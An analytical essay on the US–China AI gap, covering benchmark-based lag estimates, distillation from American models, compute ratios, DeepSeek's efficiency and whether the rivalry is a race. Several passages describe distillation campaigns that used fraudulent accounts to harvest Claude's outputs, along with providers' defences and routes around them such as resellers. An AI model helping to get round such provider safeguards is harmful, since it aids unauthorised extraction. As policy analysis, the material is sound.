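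Using open-weight models to represent Chinese models has made little difference so far, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have had open weights. In Epoch's September scores, the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus was China's best model for one week in the spring of 2026, about one point ahead of the best open one. The error could grow now that Alibaba is keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private. If the strongest Chinese models are closed, studies of open-weight models will overstate China's lag.

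### Whether the gap is widening

The table applies all three methods to the September edition of Epoch's scores for the Chinese record-holders of the previous two years. It shows how many months each model was behind the American frontier when it was released, without Epoch's one-point allowance.

| Chinese model | Release | Since the last US record-holder it passed | Since the first US model above it | By the US trend line |
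|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

By every method, the gap grew during 2025 and was smaller in July 2026 than at the start of that year, though K3 was still further behind than R1 had been. The decimals overstate how certain the changes between rows are. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 points, which the American trend line passed seven months before K3's release, to 159.7 points, which it passed three months before.

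The gap therefore probably did narrow in mid-2026, but some commentators exaggerated how much. A few days after K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The Artificial Analysis index suggested the same at the time, but the ECI still showed a lead of four or five months.

In Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a research scholar at GovAI, an AI policy institute, complains that people keep describing China as "catching up" although evaluations consistently show it behind. China can be behind and still be catching up. On Epoch's scores, Chinese models gained on American ones between the spring and July of 2026, though not over the whole period since R1.

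Estimates from the autumn differ. On 5 October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, down from 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The firm used LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A LiveBench score is roughly the percentage of available marks earned, so zero means no marks and 3% fairly describes the lead, unlike the 2.7% on Arena.

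A 3% lead on LiveBench may not be small. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more. As models approach full marks, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at problems harder than any in the test. LiveBench also ranked only three Chinese models among its top 15. The 3% gap is good evidence that a cheap Chinese model can handle ordinary questions almost as well as the best American ones, but weaker evidence about how they compare at the frontier.

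American companies then released a series of stronger models. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. The index had changed since July, so these scores cannot show how much the gap has grown.

Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch report that put the gap between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. Both companies have since released newer models, and the two compared may not be each country's best. Still, this is the most recent estimate of the gap in months that is based on test results.

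The nine-month figure is based on a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach nine months if Chinese developers lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models. Those are plausible reasons for a wider gap, and Zhipu's reported delays are consistent with one. But the rule on rented chips had been in force for about a week when the article appeared, too little time to affect a finished model.

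The gap has probably widened since July 2026, from about five months to six or seven. There is less evidence for this than for the earlier narrowing, because independent testers have published little about the newest Chinese models. A score for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same edition of the ECI as Fable 5.2 would be a much better test than any of the autumn figures.

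## How Chinese developers keep up with less computing power

Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of the leading American developers' computing power, but their best models are only about seven months behind. This is partly because catching up takes fewer resources than leading. A developer in second place can train on the leader's outputs, use methods the leader has already tested and buy training data after its price has fallen. Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of each chip, and they can hire from a very large pool of researchers. Whether Chinese progress would slow down if American progress did depends on how much each of these factors contributes.

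### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to measure how much distillation helps Chinese developers. ChinaTalk, which describes IFP's method, considers this the best work on the question so far. IFP starts from the 16-to-1 ratio, which already includes the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculates that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

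80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits a simple rule in which every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and four times the chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months. If *R* is the compute ratio, the rule is:

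lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(*R*)

| American compute per unit of Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months |
| 8 | 9.8 months |
| 16 | 13 months |
| 32 | 16.3 months |

The first row uses a ratio of 5, Epoch AI's older estimate, for April 2025. At that ratio, compute alone would produce roughly the lead that American models have, leaving nothing for distillation to explain. A ratio of 5 is probably too low for late 2026, but a model released in 2026 benefits from research its developer did in 2025, so the right ratio may be between 5 and 16.

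A Chinese developer with fewer users to serve can put more of its chips into one training run, so comparing total compute may also be misleading. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run.

IFP had little evidence for its figure of 6.5 months. It relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. In one DeepSeek experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The gain was large, but the test covered only one subject, and the small model was far weaker than the one that produced the examples. It is therefore hard to infer how much Claude's outputs help a large Chinese model that is already nearly as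 good as Claude.

IFP calculates that the American advantage in compute should give a 13-month lead, and that distillation shortens it by 6.5 months. That leaves almost exactly the gap that analysts measure, so both estimates can be right only if nothing else helped Chinese developers. ChinaTalk also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than the measured one, because American companies hold back their best models. If the lead is nine months, Chinese developers have made up only four of the 13 months, and IFP's figure for distillation would be too high unless the advantage in compute is worth more than 13 months.

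Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reached a conclusion similar to IFP's. Hindustan Times reports that he estimates the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk describes other estimates as broadly similar but quite variable.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation was a normal engineering technique long before it became a diplomatic issue. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites a 2015 paper on it by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The dispute is about Chinese companies collecting a rival's outputs without permission and on a very large scale.

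American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If a model solves a hard problem once in every 100 attempts, its developer has to run all 100 to get one good example. A rival with access to a stronger model that always solves the problem can get a good example by asking that model once.

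This advantage is smaller for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that imitation degrades badly over many steps. A student model trained on a teacher's successful work gets few examples of the mistakes it will make itself, so it may not learn to recover from them. It can still do well on benchmarks of short questions.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which favours government action, acknowledges that training a model on another model's outputs does not always improve it, and that large-scale distillation still takes substantial compute. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to give a new model basic reasoning skills, but denies that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. On this view, Chinese developers could carry on without access to American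 models.

But a developer can distil first and then use its own reinforcement learning to correct the weaknesses. OpenAI has reported that recent campaigns combine generated data with extensive cleaning and further reinforcement learning, according to America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The limits of pure imitation are therefore only a partial objection to IFP's estimate. Distillation may save a Chinese developer the early part of the work, though the developer would still have to do the rest itself.

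### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. ChinaTalk attributes roughly 13 million of these to MiniMax, a Chinese start-up that concentrated on *agentic coding*, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In September Anthropic said that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and that five Chinese firms had exchanged more than 180 million over five months.

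In July the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 with banned American chips in Thailand and data illicitly obtained from American laboratories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same month.

Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that at private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no firm commitment.

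According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, and several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a critical account of the American response, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped set up to advance safety research.

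Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to know that somebody collected Claude's answers on this scale, but it cannot see what the collectors did with them. It also competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* rates the value of the campaigns reported in February as very mixed, but says the companies may also have used Claude in ways that Anthropic did not detect.

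Some evidence of deliberate distillation comes from outside the American companies. Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Both could also result from training on recent web pages, which contain a good deal of chatbot text.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The documents describe companies that automate the process and specialists who prepare the training material. Much of this work produces small models for specific tasks, so it is stronger evidence about how AI spreads through Chinese industry than about the country's flagship models.

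The accusation against Alibaba surprised some observers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had argued that independent start-ups distil because they lack good data, and that companies such as Alibaba have less need to because their other businesses supply it. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big technology companies distilling. If Anthropic's September figures are right, Alibaba's shopping business does not supply the kind of data needed to train a model to write software.

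By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One reported motive was to avoid trouble with Washington. Another, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, was Zhang's belief that a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would struggle to overtake it.

### The defences introduced in autumn 2026

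Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect customers who are collecting training data. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. It expects the measures to cost it perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue, which suggests that it considers distillation harmful.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests the measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%. Both results are self-reported, and Anthropic's excludes any collection it doesn't detect.

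Even a cut this large could leave plenty of data. If Chinese firms collected 180 million messages in five months, a 90% reduction would leave 18 million, more than Anthropic reported in February. A 99% reduction would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Each message may now be less useful because it no longer contains the full reasoning.

The protection is weakest for programming. Customers who use Claude to write software have to see what it does to their files, so Anthropic cannot hide those actions. Anyone with the resulting program can also run it to check whether the work is good. Resellers give Chinese users access to Claude through other countries, and some sell records of their customers' conversations. Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that companies cannot solve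 the problem alone because their defences do not change the incentive to copy.

### Methods, data, theft and staff

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation". The term comes from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind a leader, and it covers every way a developer can save money by following another. For example, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, rivals learned that the approach worked and could spend their computing power on it without testing as many alternatives.

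Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that this requirement could be falling up to 60-fold a year, though a critic in the discussion below it thinks that is too high. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute could match an American model after about eight months without buying more chips. At 16-fold a year, it would take twelve months. These rates already include some of the benefit of distillation, so these delays cannot be added to IFP's 6.5 months.

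Developers behind the frontier can also save money by buying training material later. Frontier developers pay specialist firms for new datasets and for *reinforcement-learning environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The firms often sell the same products to other customers months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer that waits, pays a tenth as much and spends the savings elsewhere. This is legal, and hiding Claude's reasoning does not prevent it.

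Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most improvements in efficiency, which researchers have usually attributed to new algorithms. If so, cheap data could matter a great deal, because a follower can buy or copy much of what made the leader's software better.

Theft and staff moves are much harder to measure, and IFP's estimate covers neither. A spy could steal a model's weights or an unpublished training method, and an engineer who changes jobs brings knowledge of which experiments failed. A developer that stole weights would have the finished model at once, whereas a new employee with a good idea still needs chips to test it.

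### DeepSeek's efficiency and the $6 million figure

The rival explanation is that Chinese developers have become unusually good at working with few chips. DeepSeek, the best-known example, built R1 on an earlier model called V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, an older design that DeepSeek refined. The network contains many small groups of parameters and sends each token to only a few of them, which greatly reduces the computation.

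DeepSeek also invented Multi-head Latent Attention, which saves memory. A language model normally stores information about every token it has read, and this can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's method compresses this information, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. AI Under Heaven says Chinese laboratories lead the world in this kind of research.

The claim that DeepSeek trained its model for $6 million helped cause the January 2025 fall in share prices, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in a day. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million.

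The report states that the $6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the price of the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of one training run, but a very poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent to develop the ability to do that run. The fair comparison is with the cost of an American company's final run. 80,000 Hours says American companies were then spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models, so DeepSeek's run was probably several times cheaper, though part of the saving came from training its model later.

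*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. This suggests that developers short of chips should fall behind. But the paper also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A difference that large could outweigh a 16-fold disadvantage in chips.

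However, the 61-fold figure compares extremes, and distillation could account for some of it. When a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, its compute total leaves out the computing used to develop the stronger model, so the developer looks more efficient than it is.

A further objection, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, is that an innovation closes the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. Chinese developers publish most of their methods, so American companies can use them on far more chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this openness also lets Chinese laboratories build on one another's work more quickly. That could give them an advantage over American companies, which share fewer of their methods with each other, but nobody has shown that the advantage amounts to several months of progress.

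### Where China's researchers work

More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them then left. MacroPolo, a former research centre on the Chinese economy, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had studied in China as undergraduates, 28% worked there and 42% worked in the United States.

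Chinese AI researchers who settled in America have mostly stayed. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. OpenAI and Google draw on the same talent pool as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so counting Chinese-born researchers overstates China's advantage.

China is becoming less dependent on people who trained abroad. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese progress comes partly from innovation and not only from distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Anthropic also lists talent among the reasons China is close to the United States, alongside distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Distillation takes skilled researchers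 to do well, so talent and distillation partly overlap as explanations.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Since early 2025, Chinese models have trailed American ones by between about four and nearly eight months on Epoch's scores. The America First Policy Institute argues that the lag has been so consistent that Chinese models must be following a cycle of copying and release. But the lag has not been very steady, and even a steady lag could result from a constant ratio of Chinese to American compute, without any copying.

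The new defences provide a better test. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow from about seven months towards 13. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the gap would grow by only one month per month, so it could not reach 13 months before the spring of 2027 and would probably take much longer. If the gap is still around seven months in 2028, either distillation mattered less than IFP thought or Chinese developers found another way to get the data.

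Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips only weeks after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, so either change could explain a wider gap between Chinese and American models. ByteDance may help to separate the two effects, because the chip rule applies to it but its founder had already banned distillation from outside models. The loss of distillation is the more likely cause if companies that relied on Claude fall behind ByteDance, while the chip rule is more likely if they all slow down together.

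If K3 relied on distillation, it should also lag more on tasks where there is less American output to copy. American models refuse many requests about hacking, and K3 was well behind in cybersecurity. This is weak evidence of distillation, because Moonshot may simply have put little effort into hacking skills. A Chinese model that did something useful before any American model could would be much stronger evidence of independent progress.

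The most direct test would be to train a large model with DeepSeek's published methods on data containing no text from American models, then measure how much compute it needs to match a known American model. This would cost millions of dollars, and the hardest part might be finding enough recent text written without chatbots.

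## What makes a competition a race, and whether this one qualifies

A competition is a race if the competitors want the same thing, most of the benefit goes to whoever gets it first, and each competitor knows this and hurries. Two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule are in a race. Two restaurants on the same street may compete just as fiercely without being in a race, because there is no finish for either to reach first. Chinese AI developers save money by staying close behind American ones, but a company can follow a rival for years without trying to beat it to anything.

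A government can also hurry towards a goal that its rival has given up or never had, and so take the risks of racing without a competitor. Whether the United States and China are in a race therefore depends on what each wants and what each believes about the other.

### Arms races, security dilemmas and economic rivalry

In an *arms race*, states build up weapons in response to each other. The term became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build the strongest navy, according to James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank. An arms race doesn't need a finish line. Britain, for example, wanted to stay ahead permanently, however many battleships that took. Lewis rejects the term for AI because it is a software tool built mostly by profit-seeking companies. His objection is more convincing for chatbots than for models that can find flaws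 in an enemy's computer systems.

A *security dilemma* can cause an arms race between states that would both prefer to avoid one. Each state arms to feel safe, which makes the other feel less safe, so it arms too. AI makes this more likely because governments have to guess what their rivals have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are harder to count than battleships and that tests of them are often misleading.

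Both sides can gain from ordinary economic rivalry. A Chinese factory that uses AI well may take customers from an American one, but it also sells cheaper goods to American buyers.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sorts AI competition into four types. He spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and is now a fellow at the Asia Society, a New York non-profit.

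| Type | How it works | Graylin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple race | The first to reach a fixed target wins | The lead on benchmarks changes monthly and brings no lasting advantage |
| Arms race | Rivals keep secrets and deny each other technology | AI spreads too quickly to contain |
| Innovation race | There are many rounds and many winners | Fits robots and AI agents |
| Platform race | The contest never ends, and widespread adoption decides who does well | Fits open models and cloud services |

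Graylin thinks the United States is investing mainly in the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. Only his simple race meets the three conditions above for being a race. His types can overlap. A Chinese open-weight model may both win users abroad, as in a platform race, and help the Chinese army, as in an arms race.

Two simple games show when it matters whether a rival is racing. In both, each government can either hurry or take care, and the numbers measure how good the result is for the government choosing.

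| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 4 | 0 |
| Hurry | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a stag hunt | 2 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, so intelligence about the rival's plans doesn't affect a government's choice. In the *stag hunt*, each government does best by doing the same as the other. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hurry, taking care is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and hurrying is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Hurrying is better when *p* is above one third, so a government that would much prefer mutual restraint will still race if it thinks its rival is more likely than that to race.

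Graylin believes the commercial side of the competition is closer to a stag hunt, and the military side to a prisoner's dilemma played over many rounds. In his stag hunt, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, alone while China hunts hares, which are practical uses of AI. The comparison is awkward because a lone hunter cannot catch a stag, but one country might well build superintelligence by itself, though making it safe may require both.

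### The Moon, the missile gap and the German bomb

The space race comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in April 1961. Six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The goal was precise, and most of the prestige would go to the country that got there first.

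Even so, the Soviet Union did not approve its own landing programme until 1964, three years into the American effort. It denied having one for the remaining five years of the race, and kept denying it until 1989. Kennedy was also less committed to a contest than people remember. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together.

The White House compares AI with the space race in its AI Action Plan. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon and that AI has no comparable endpoint. They think one country could "win" a military AI race in a lasting sense only by using its lead to disable or subjugate the other, and they argue that anyone who wants that should say so openly.

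The "missile gap" of about 1960 was a different kind of mistake. After the first Soviet satellite, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Kennedy campaigned on the danger. By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

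During the missile gap scare, Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead, though Soviet hostility and the Soviet missile programme were both real. The episode is more useful as a reason to check claims that China is about to pull ahead than as evidence that the rivalry with China is imaginary.

Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when the Manhattan Project began. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to work. American investigators learned how far behind the Germans were in November 1944, from papers found in Strasbourg after its capture. By then the project had momentum and other purposes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he heard that there was no German bomb to fear,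 but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

The American decision to start building an atomic bomb was defensible on the evidence available, since a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. It is more troubling that the Americans kept working on the bomb after they learned in November 1944 that there was no race.

### What the Chinese government wants

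In April 2026 Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services, not to reach AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Chan was describing priorities, so his testimony doesn't imply that Beijing would refuse AGI if a Chinese company built it.

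Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI Plus guidelines do not contain the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to any one approach. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it can refer equally well to a tool with many uses or a machine that equals people.

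The Communist Party's recommendations for that plan list embodied AI as a new source of growth, alongside quantum technology, hydrogen and fusion energy, and 6G networks. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), a state-media report, quotes a manager at the start-up MiniMax who expects AI to become basic infrastructure "like water, electricity or coal", none of which has a finish line that countries could race to reach.

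State spending is harder to interpret. Investment funds guided by the Chinese state put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report cited by the Greek news site Enikos. That is less than $8 billion a year on average, while private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. But the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025, so the earlier average is a poor guide to future spending.

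How the money is spent also matters more than the total. Chan notes that robots and other embodied AI are a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. A crash programme to build AGI would require Beijing to gather the country's scarce AI chips into a few very large projects, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do this. President Xi Jinping has praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, so the government would know how to start such a programme.

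The two governments share a goal only in a loose sense. China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI, and Washington wants dominance. These aims can sustain a long rivalry, but they don't meet the first condition for a race, because each government could achieve its own idea of leadership while the other achieved a different one. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, still calls the contest a war for supremacy, but says China cares most about state control and widespread use.

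### Chinese companies that want AGI

Several Chinese developers name AGI as their goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* describes a speech Wu gave in September 2025, titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". He said AGI now seemed certain and was only "a brand-new starting point", according to the newsletter AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*.

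Wu's speech also sent Alibaba's share price up sharply, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or under $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba could still pursue AGI with about a ninth of that average, but it probably doesn't expect to get there first by building larger data centres.

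Zhipu has made a more specific commitment. In July 2026 its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how models reach decisions. *China also thinks AI could kill us* (Mint, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports both plans.

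But researchers who use the term AGI may not be aiming at the same thing. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, both argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. By their definition, a developer could win the American contest for larger language models without reaching AGI.

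### Signs of change in 2026

The Chinese government behaved much more like a competitor in a race after Anthropic released Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. The government was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, and in August Zhipu claimed to have done so. Mint also reports that in September, state security minister Chen Yixin described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

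Besides worrying about falling behind, Chen warned in the same article that foreign adversaries could use AI to spread political rumours, gather state secrets and attack critical infrastructure, as NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports. He considers keeping the Communist Party in power part of AI safety.

In October the Party and the State Council issued guidelines that again called for wider adoption of AI, faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies, and systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* counts 19 measures, which government agencies still have to turn into detailed rules. The guidelines seem to extend the earlier policy.

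A bigger departure came in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, after which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may express only the journal's own view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

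The warning could lead to very different policies. Chinese officials who come to believe in an intelligence explosion have a new reason to fear it, but also a new reason to want China to control it first. American officials went through a similar change in thinking after ChatGPT, and some concluded that they had to race.

In September, however, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said they would agree on "joint guardrails", though the Chinese account of the meeting has little detail. The talks are better evidence that both governments see shared dangers than that either has given up competing, since rivals in a race can still agree on safety rules.

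### Why China's intentions are hard to read

China's modest interest in AGI may be a result of its shortage of chips. Chan and Brookings both say that China's focus on efficiency and adoption comes partly from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on larger models when they have fewer chips and less money. If so, China's present choices don't show what it would do with more chips. If the United States relaxed its export controls because China wasn't racing, the extra chips might make China more likely to race.

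The physical evidence is ambiguous too. A data centre that runs hospital software can also train a frontier model, so Beijing could change its aim faster than it could build the equipment. The aims of private companies are not conclusive either. Chinese AI firms compete fiercely with one another, but Graylin acknowledges that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest.

Some changes would be hard for Beijing to hide, such as ordering companies to pool their chips, stopping researchers from publishing, or forbidding developers to release the weights of their best models. Rendall and colleagues note that AI does not yet have secrecy or technology controls anywhere near those of the nuclear arms race. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is a weak signal by itself, because the company could also have done so to make more money. Official denials are weak evidence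 too, as the Soviet lunar programme showed.

### Whether the United States is racing

Despite the slogans, American officials have not agreed on what winning means. For some Biden officials, it meant reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and his colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Sacks was describing a platform race, which has no end. By allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the administration may be helping America win users for its technology while hurting its chances of reaching AGI first.

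The United States is hurrying, at least in military AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. China is hurrying on chips, where its Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against American controls. But Beijing slowed its own AI companies by advising them against buying H200 chips. A government that believed AGI was two years away would probably have let them buy every chip they could.

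The companies meet the conditions for a race better than the countries do. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Zhipu all say they want AGI, and they release models within weeks of one another. Much of that race takes place within each country, since OpenAI's most dangerous rival is Anthropic. The two governments have a broad economic rivalry, and they face a security dilemma in areas such as hacking, where Beijing's response to Mythos is the clearest example. They are not yet both racing to AGI, although people in each government may believe the other is.

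The second condition, a prize that goes mainly to the winner, depends on whether a short lead in AI could become permanent. Believing that it could is enough to affect officials' behaviour, even if they are wrong.

### How Washington came to see a race

American fears of losing to China in AI began in 2017, when Beijing published its development plan. The contractor Booz Allen and CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials the same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

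In 2018, when senators questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that rules on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In late 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that the United States might be losing "the AI arms race". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what the two countries were racing towards. They compared the anxiety with American fears of the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s and of Japan in the 1980s, but accepted that Chinese military AI and surveillance were serious concerns.

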